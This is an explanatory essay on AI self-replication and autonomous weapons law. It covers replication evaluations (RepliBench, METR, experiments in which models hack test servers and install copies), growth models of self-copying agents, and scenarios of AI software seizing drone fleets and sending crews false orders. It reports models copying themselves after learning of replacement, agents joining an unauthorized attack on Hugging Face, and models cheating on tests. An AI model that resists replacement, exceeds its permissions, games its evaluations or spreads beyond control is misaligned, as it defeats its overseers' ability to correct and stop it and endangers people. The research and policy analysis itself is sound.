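Each copy of the Slammer worm existed only in a computer's working memory and vanished when the machine restarted. But security researchers saw Slammer spreading again in late 2016, almost 14 years after it first spread, because some owners had never fixed the flaw it used.

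The NotPetya malware spread far beyond its target. According to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence released it against Ukraine in June 2017. Within hours it had disabled computers at multinational companies, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and had reached Russia's own state oil company. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Maersk recovered by reinstalling about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

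Both worms used a fixed set of methods, so people could stop them by repairing particular flaws. An AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps, could in principle find new flaws to exploit. But far fewer computers could host it, because the model is large and needs a specialized chip that costs thousands of dollars. A model with 27 billion parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, over 100 million times as much as Slammer.

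### What autonomous replication requires

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined the ability they called "autonomous replication and adaptation." They worked at ARC Evals, since renamed METR. An AI system has this ability to the extent that it can do four things without human help:

- make money, for example through freelance work or crime
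- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install itself on new computers and improve itself
- recognize when a plan is failing and try another

A program that could install copies of itself but not pay for their computing power would stop when the first bill came due, unless it stole that power. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately did not include escape from the developer as a requirement in their definition, because somebody might leak or steal the model.

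The researchers' results are now dated. They built four agents from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude and gave them 12 tasks, which they considered easier than replication. The agents completed only the simplest tasks. In a supervised test, one agent was supposed to deceive a volunteer but researched a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate, but that the tests could not rule out replication by the next generation.

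### What tests found in 2025 and 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of tests called RepliBench, which covers the smaller skills an AI would need to copy itself. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running.

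AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. If each of four steps had an independent 60 percent chance of success, all four would succeed only about 13 percent of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

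In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence by instructing models to break into deliberately vulnerable test servers and install a working copy of an AI. Excluding runs in which the model refused, a Claude model from May 2025 succeeded in about one in 18 attempts, and one released nine months later succeeded in about four in five. The Claude models were copying a freely available model rather than themselves. Some freely available models did copy themselves, and the best succeeded in about a third of attempts.

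In one demonstration, a single instruction started a chain of three copies on servers in three countries. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the team ended it. Each copy took about 54 minutes on average, nearly 400 times as long as one of the Slammer worm's early doublings.

The experiment shows that a copy can make another copy, but it doesn't establish that R would be above 1 on the real internet. The researchers supplied every computer, each with a suitable chip and an easily exploited flaw. If one attempt in ten succeeds and adds one copy, the population grows only if each copy makes more than ten attempts, on average, before somebody shuts it down. The copies also have to find enough poorly protected computers that are powerful enough to run them.

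*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. The rating measures the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. It covers only models released up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement that Air and colleagues measured.

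METR assesses the risk indirectly, by estimating a model's "time horizon," the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete in half of its attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, this was about 2 hours and 40 minutes. A deliberately aggressive projection put it at about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, which METR judged still too short for a model to replicate while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. METR also found that agents do worse in everyday settings than on tests. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

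Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, put the time horizon needed for autonomous replication at weeks. Whether models have reached it depends on how their test results are scored. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours (less than two working days) if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) if they count as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR does not consider its test reliable at the upper end, and companies have released stronger models since.

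As of December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to. But Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy themselves under pressure, for example after learning that a newer model would replace them. Ordinary work can also involve copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep an online service balanced across several computers. A person who wanted a self-copying AI could also tell it to spread, as Air and colleagues did.

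### Income, computing power and shutdown

METR defines rogue replication as an AI's ability to acquire and keep the resources it needs to operate independently of people, despite efforts to shut it down. Kinniment and colleagues describe how a population of these AIs might grow by earning or stealing money and spending it on computing power to run more copies, which would bring in more money. The copies could also pay for faster computers or train more capable successors. Grey and Segerie add that copies which made more money or were harder to detect would replace the others, much as in natural selection.

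AI software that copies itself could multiply very fast on rented computers, because each day's income could pay for the next day's copies. Suppose a copy costs $100 a day to run. If each copy earns $90 a day, the population shrinks by 10 percent a day, but if each earns $110, it doubles in about a week. A robot would first have to earn the price of another robot, which Forethought estimated would take about five months of work.

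The copies would eventually run short of income. At $100 a day each, a million copies would cost $36.5 billion a year. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime to the FBI in 2024. If the copies took all of that, it would pay for about 450,000 of them. Honest work might bring in more, but they would have to compete for it with the AI services that companies already sell.

AI software that copies itself could steal computing power instead of renting it, though the owners might notice and switch the machines off. Even millions of copies would still depend on people to run the power stations and chip factories.

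Shutting down such a population could be hard if its copies were spread across many companies and countries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that no single authority could order all of them to stop. It suggests that organizations limit the number of agents, their computing resources and their total spending before deploying them.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, combine gains and losses in a simple model. If N agents each try to add more agents over a period of length τ, the population changes according to

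τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

Here q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents each success adds, and μ is the share of agents lost in each period, for instance because their money runs out or somebody shuts them down. An agent lasts 1/μ periods on average, so R is κq/μ. As with robots, the population grows only if R is above 1.

The result is different if the agents work together, because a large group may succeed where a small one would fail. Suppose that each success doubles the group and that 20 percent of agents are lost in each period. A group of 10 with a 10 percent chance of success per period has an R of 0.5 and shrinks. A group of 1,000 with a 30 percent chance has an R of 1.5 and grows, although its members are no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

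If there is such a threshold, a partial defense could be enough. Destroying 99.9 percent of a robot population that doubled every month would delay it by only ten months, but pushing a cooperating population below its critical size would make it die out. The threshold would also make small tests less reassuring, since ten agents might fail at something that 1,000 could do.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model and do not predict where the threshold would be for real systems. They assume that suitable computers never become scarce and that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones, both of which favor growth.

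A population can also grow by recruiting agents that are already running. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test coordinated an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Crawley and Tanaka treat this as an example of recruitment, but the agents were not an independent population because OpenAI was providing the computing power.

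### From software to a drone fleet

Copying software does not add any weapons, so even a million copies of an AI would not change N, the number of drones in the formula N × k × T. But the copies might take control of drones that people had already built. The table shows the stages of such an attack from start to finish.

| Stage | What it requires | Who provides it today |
|---|---|---|
| The software multiplies | Computers, electricity and money | Cloud companies and other computer owners |
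| It takes over a fleet | Access to the system that commands the drones | The army that owns them |
| The drones launch | Charged batteries, explosives and targets within range | Factories, drivers and crews |
| They attack again | Fresh batteries, ammunition and repairs | Crews near the front |
| New drones replace the losses | Parts, factories and transport | Workers and suppliers in many countries |

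Copies of the AI would probably stay in data centers and send the drones orders or a much simpler program, because a typical small drone's computer could not hold the models that Air and colleagues tested. Defenders could try to cut the connection between the data centers and the drones. Drones that fly without a connection, like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia, would have to receive their new orders before launch, while crews were still handling the drones.

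Most of a country's drones would be useless to the software at any given moment, because they would be in crates without batteries or explosives. Ukraine and Russia together make about 38,000 small drones a day. If the software took over ten days' output, or 380,000 drones, and all of them were armed, charged and close to people, they would kill about 16,000 people at a rate of 24 drones per death. Even if every drone killed one person, the death toll would be 380,000, well below a million, and nearly all the victims would be in one region.

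Without crews to service the machines, the attack would stop within about an hour for small drones and within a day or two for Reapers and armed ground robots. Crews who had seen their own machines attack people would be unlikely to rearm them.

Drone crews might keep working if they did not know that AI software had entered their command network, because they prepare drones on orders and the software could send false ones. Kinniment and colleagues also thought that AI copies might pay people to commit crimes. Either method could prolong a drone attack, but an attack on the crews' own side would be hard to hide for long.

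Copying could make recovery much harder. Maersk resumed work after NotPetya by rebuilding its network, but an army might have to ground its drones for months if copies of an AI survived elsewhere and kept finding new ways in. The copies could also attack several countries' fleets at once, particularly if those countries used the same control software, and cause deaths in more than one region. The most dangerous target might be a country's nuclear forces, because a brief drone attack on them could start a war that people then continued themselves.

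### A program with three instructions

Turchin argues that a standing robot army lowers the intelligence an AI would need to kill on a vast scale. An AI with no weapons would have to design some and find a way to make them. If a large robot army already existed, a program with three instructions (find a human, kill the human, repeat) might be enough.

Turchin thinks this partly resolves the dispute over whether to worry about drones or superintelligence. An AI well short of superintelligence could use the army that people had built, and a more capable one might do the same if it had no time to develop its own weapons. Hackers could also give the command, or someone could give it by accident. Turchin compares such an accident to the false alarms that have nearly led to nuclear war.

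Much of the necessary intelligence would already be in the weapons. Finding a human is a hard problem for a computer, but the drones' designers would have solved it before any intruder got in.

The "repeat" step is harder because Turchin's program leaves out charging, reloading and repair, which take large numbers of people in today's armies. A standing army therefore makes the first attack easier but doesn't make the weapons last longer.

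Armies might themselves remove the need for human crews to service their weapons. Turchin's list of possible future weapons includes a self-sufficient swarm with its own repair and resupply drones. Commanders would have good reason to want one, because servicing robots near the front is dangerous. But if an intruder took over such a swarm, withdrawing the crews would no longer stop it. The number of weapons would still be limited unless the factories that supplied the swarm also ran without people.

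Turchin mentions simple restrictions that could make autonomous drones safer, such as switching off after ten hours or staying inside a set area. An intruder might be able to delete a restriction written in software. A separate timer that physically cut the power would be harder to disable remotely.

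## How law and safety rules treat duration and self-replication

For more than a century, law has required some mines to disable themselves. Governments wrote these rules to protect sailors and farmers rather than to prevent a global catastrophe. No arms treaty bans a machine for being able to copy itself.

### Time limits on mines

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, sea mines broke loose and drifted through busy waters. China, which was neutral, told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people. The conference adopted a convention on sea mines. Its preamble says the aims were to reduce the severity of war and keep peaceful shipping as safe as possible (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy).

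The first article, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, forbids navies from laying unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. An anchored mine has no fixed time limit but must become harmless as soon as it breaks free. The one-hour limit therefore applies to the mines whose position nobody can predict.

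The convention has had less force than its wording suggests. According to the legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it does not cover modern mines that detect a ship without contact, and it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. One reason is a clause that makes it binding only if every country in the war has joined. It has still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding.

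The limits for landmines are more detailed. They come from Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. Antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance must meet two standards:

- No more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a backup that makes it stop working, for example when its battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

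Hand-laid mines must meet the same standards unless they are in a marked, guarded and fenced area. If an army scattered a million mines that just met the standards, up to 100,000 could remain intact after 30 days and up to 1,000 could still work after 120 days.

Self-destruct mechanisms in mines may fail more often in war than in tests. The US military expected about one in 10,000 to fail. It used roughly 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War, so about 12 should have remained. In 2002, congressional auditors reported that a clearance company had found nearly 2,000 in just one part of Kuwait. Many had probably stopped working as their batteries died, but people still had to clear them.

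A shutdown failure rate of one in 1,000 would be far too high for a weapon that could copy itself, because the few machines that kept running could rebuild the whole population. The new machines might also inherit the fault that kept the earlier ones from shutting down.

Most countries eventually decided that self-destruct timers were not a sufficient safeguard even for mines. The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines makes no exception for those that destroy themselves. The United States, which wanted to keep some self-destructing mines, did not join.

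### Why the Red Cross wants to limit duration

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed similar limits for autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended banning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all others, it recommended limits on the types of target, where and in what situations armies use them, how long they operate and how many attacks they make. It also wanted people to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

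Before an attack, the law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. But as Anews explains, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The longer the weapon operates, the more likely it is that circumstances have changed since the commander made the decision.

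Suppose a weapon is watching a road, and in any given hour there is a 1 percent chance that a school bus will come past and that the software will mistake it for a military truck. The chance of at least one such mistake in t hours is

1 − 0.99^t

The probability is 1 percent for a one-hour mission, about 52 percent for three days and over 99.9 percent for 30 days. Limiting the area also lowers the probability, because a smaller area has fewer roads and buses.

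These limits do not depend on how many people the weapon could kill in total. They apply to each attack, so an army could launch a million drones today, each for half an hour within a small area, and another million tomorrow. If the drones attacked only lawful targets, the time limit would not stop the army. A time limit caps T, the working life of each weapon, in the formula N × k × T. But T is already short for small drones, and their danger comes from N, the number of weapons.

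In a working paper presented in August, the ICRC (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It also asks that other autonomous weapons be limited to "military objectives by nature," a legal term for things that are military in themselves, such as tanks and warships. A bridge or a fuel depot can become a lawful target only through its location, purpose or use, which is harder for software to judge. By this standard, the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia would be unlawful even though its software was looking for propane tanks rather than people.

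### China's five criteria

China's proposal comes closer to the distinction between weapons that people can stop and weapons they can't. In a 2018 working paper, it listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- They are lethal.
- They operate without human control through the whole task.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets.
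- They evolve, which means that they learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expected.

The 2018 paper included these as part of a definition. China did not use the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons until a 2022 paper, which allowed for "acceptable" ones that people could still control.

If a weapon must have all five of China's characteristics, almost no weapon would qualify, because most armies want an off switch and adding one takes a weapon out of the category. The list also doesn't match the test for a difference in kind. A drone that nobody can recall during a 20-minute flight is impossible to terminate, but it does not persist. A robot factory that builds armed copies of itself would fall outside the category if it had a working off switch. China also uses "evolution" to mean learning, which a machine can do without copying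 itself.

Legal scholars Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon able to learn by rewriting its own rules during use would almost certainly be illegal already, because nobody could test it properly beforehand. They think such weapons may be worth banning in advance. But they object to making this ability part of the general definition of autonomous weapons, and warn that governments can choose demanding definitions for political reasons. Britain once defined autonomous systems as those able to understand "higher-level intent and direction," and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

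China's support for a ban has also been limited. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China among 40 countries that wanted new law, with the note "on use only." Under such a ban, a state could lawfully develop and store the weapons until a war began.

### The negotiations in 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026, and they repeated the appeal on August 25, 2026. The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* quotes their warning, about machines targeting people, that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line." The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* reports that they cited a widening gap between technology and regulation and a growing risk to civilians. Like the ICRC's earlier proposals, the appeal is about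 who decides to kill and what happens to civilians.

A group of government experts had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. It also listed measures that states should take:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself
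- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through learning

Unlike the mine rules, the draft set no permitted failure rate and no time limit in hours or days, so an army could decide that a month was short enough.

States changed the draft before they adopted it in September. Austria's delegate complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations' meeting transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that the text was "substantially diluted in the last hours," according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous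 weapons talks in Geneva*. The measures to reduce harm to civilians were among the parts that appeared weaker, so the draft's limits on duration and scale may differ from what states accepted.

Even the adopted text is not binding, and some states want it to stay that way. In another session transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said that the text creates no new obligations and should not become the basis for a treaty. It also said that the paragraph on mission parameters still lets a weapon act by itself within limits a person approved beforehand. On that reading, a person could authorize a very long mission once, and the weapon would never need to change its instructions.

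The text then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended early on November 21. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the proposal failed, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. Russia had argued in September that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

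The new mandate goes a step beyond discussion. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts can now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty and pointed out that 163 states had called in a UN General Assembly committee in October for negotiations.

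The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block what all the others want. The General Assembly can decide by vote, and states could also negotiate a separate treaty, as they did to ban antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could be stronger, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

### Rules on things that copy themselves

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring microbes, other biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Many of the weapons it covers can replicate, but the ban does not depend on replication. The convention covers both smallpox and anthrax, although only smallpox spreads easily between people. It also covers ricin, a poison from castor beans that cannot multiply. A laboratory may keep a small amount of a dangerous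 microbe to develop a vaccine, but may not make tons of it for war.

The Biological Weapons Convention has two advantages as a model for rules on self-replicating weapons. It applies before anyone uses a weapon, and it does not require proof that the weapon would spread. Its members have also agreed that it covers artificially created agents, so it would presumably apply to mirror bacteria made as a weapon. It does not cover a self-replicating robot made of metal and silicon, however, because such a robot is not a biological agent.

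The most direct rules about self-copying machines are voluntary. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit Drexler co-founded in 1986, developed guidelines for molecular nanotechnology after a 1999 workshop. The central guideline is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also discourage evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems and call for information to be copied without errors, since a copying mistake could remove a safeguard.

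The guidelines suggest several ways to keep a replicator dependent on people. Designers could make it need an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, make it wait for broadcast instructions before copying itself, or program it to stop on a set date. The first two lower its closure, the share of its needs that it can supply itself. The third limits its persistence. But no inspector enforces these measures, and someone who wanted an uncontrollable replicator could ignore them.

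AI companies have written rules about software that copies itself, and several have since weakened them. As Air and colleagues recount, Anthropic's safety policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter security measures and controls on use. In 2024 the company changed it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from its "tracked" to its "research" categories, so the ability to replicate no longer delays a model's release.

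Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its 2024 framework had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, but the 2025 version left it out.

The companies weakened these rules while models were getting much better at copying AI software onto other computers. One reasonable defense of the change is that copying does no harm by itself and companies still have thresholds for more directly dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A model that could spread widely would probably need to be good at hacking. But a hacking test doesn't measure whether the copies could pay for computing power or survive attempts to shut them down. A company that tests only for hacking could therefore fail to detect whether R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 0.9 or 1.1.

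The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists models that copy themselves among the risks that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should consider. But it sets no limit on replication and does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

General laws of war might already forbid a self-replicating weapon. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions bans attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, and an attack by armed machines that multiplied without control would be a clear example. But the ban wouldn't necessarily stop a state from building such a weapon, particularly if the state claimed it could switch the machines off. Several major military powers, including the United States, India and Israel, have not joined the protocol.

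Limits on individual weapons would be easy to evade if the weapons could copy themselves. Suppose a rule allows each machine to operate for 24 hours and make ten attacks. If each machine builds two copies before its time is up, the tenth generation of copies has 1,024 machines, which can make 10,240 attacks in total without any machine breaking the rule. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the original machine and all its descendants together.

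### What each kind of ban would miss

A ban limited to weapons that persist or replicate would not cover the drones most likely to kill a million people in the near future. The table compares this limited ban with the ICRC's proposal and with a ban on all autonomous weapons.

| | Ban on all autonomous weapons | ICRC proposal | Ban only on persistent or replicating weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of half-hour drones that choose human targets | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
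| A gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Banned unless exempt | Allowed with limits | Allowed |
| Armed machines that copy themselves and target people | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Drones with human pilots, built by a fully automated industry | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless the ban covers factories |
| AI software that copies itself but controls no weapons | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

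Supporters of a broad ban object to more than the number of people autonomous weapons could kill. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that the ICRC, campaigners and many governments want to prohibit weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. Such a ban would cover a single massacre by drones as well as attacks that killed a million people. It might also keep the weapons from criminals and armed groups. The UN human rights office fears these groups will otherwise find them increasingly easy to obtain.

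The Future of Life Institute's statement says that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be an early test of whether countries can cooperate on AI. The institute would exempt missile defenses, because they do not target people. Jones argues that even an unenforceable treaty could do more good than harm, as the Biological Weapons Convention has. The Soviet biological weapons program shows how much can go undetected under a treaty without inspections, although the convention may still have discouraged other governments.

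The main obstacle to restricting these weapons is that armies already value them. A government at war is unlikely to give up drones that still work when the enemy jams their radio links. If the only options are no agreement and a broad ban that the main producing countries reject, mass-produced drones will remain legal in those countries.

A narrow ban on self-replicating weapons would be easier to accept, since no country would have to give anything up. States set a precedent in the CCW itself when they agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before armies had deployed them widely. A ban on self-replicating weapons would also address the one kind of robotic weapon whose harm has no built-in limit. It could simply prohibit any armed machine, and any system that builds one, from copying itself without parts that people control.

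Persistence would be harder to write into such a ban. Under a 30-day limit, a drone that waited beside a road for 29 days would be legal, while an unarmed surveillance boat might become illegal if it were later given a gun. Governments could also sign a narrow ban to look responsible while they built millions of autonomous drones. That is a good reason not to offer the ban as a substitute for the broader rules, but a treaty could contain both. States could add a paragraph on self-copying weapons to the text they plan to develop by 2028, and it might meet less resistance than the paragraphs on human control.

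Neither ban would deal with an industry that could sustain itself without people. Its factories might make cars and solar panels, and its owners might keep a human pilot for every drone, so nothing it made would count as an autonomous weapon. The industry could still switch to making weapons later, when it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

The closest precedent for regulating civilian industry is probably the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires countries to declare certain chemical plants and let inspectors visit them. A similar agreement could require governments to report which steps in making chips, robots and power equipment still need people, and to keep a few essential steps under human control. But an inspector can recognize the ingredients of a nerve agent at a single plant, whereas thousands of mines, factories and power stations could each pass an inspection even if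 together they no longer needed people.
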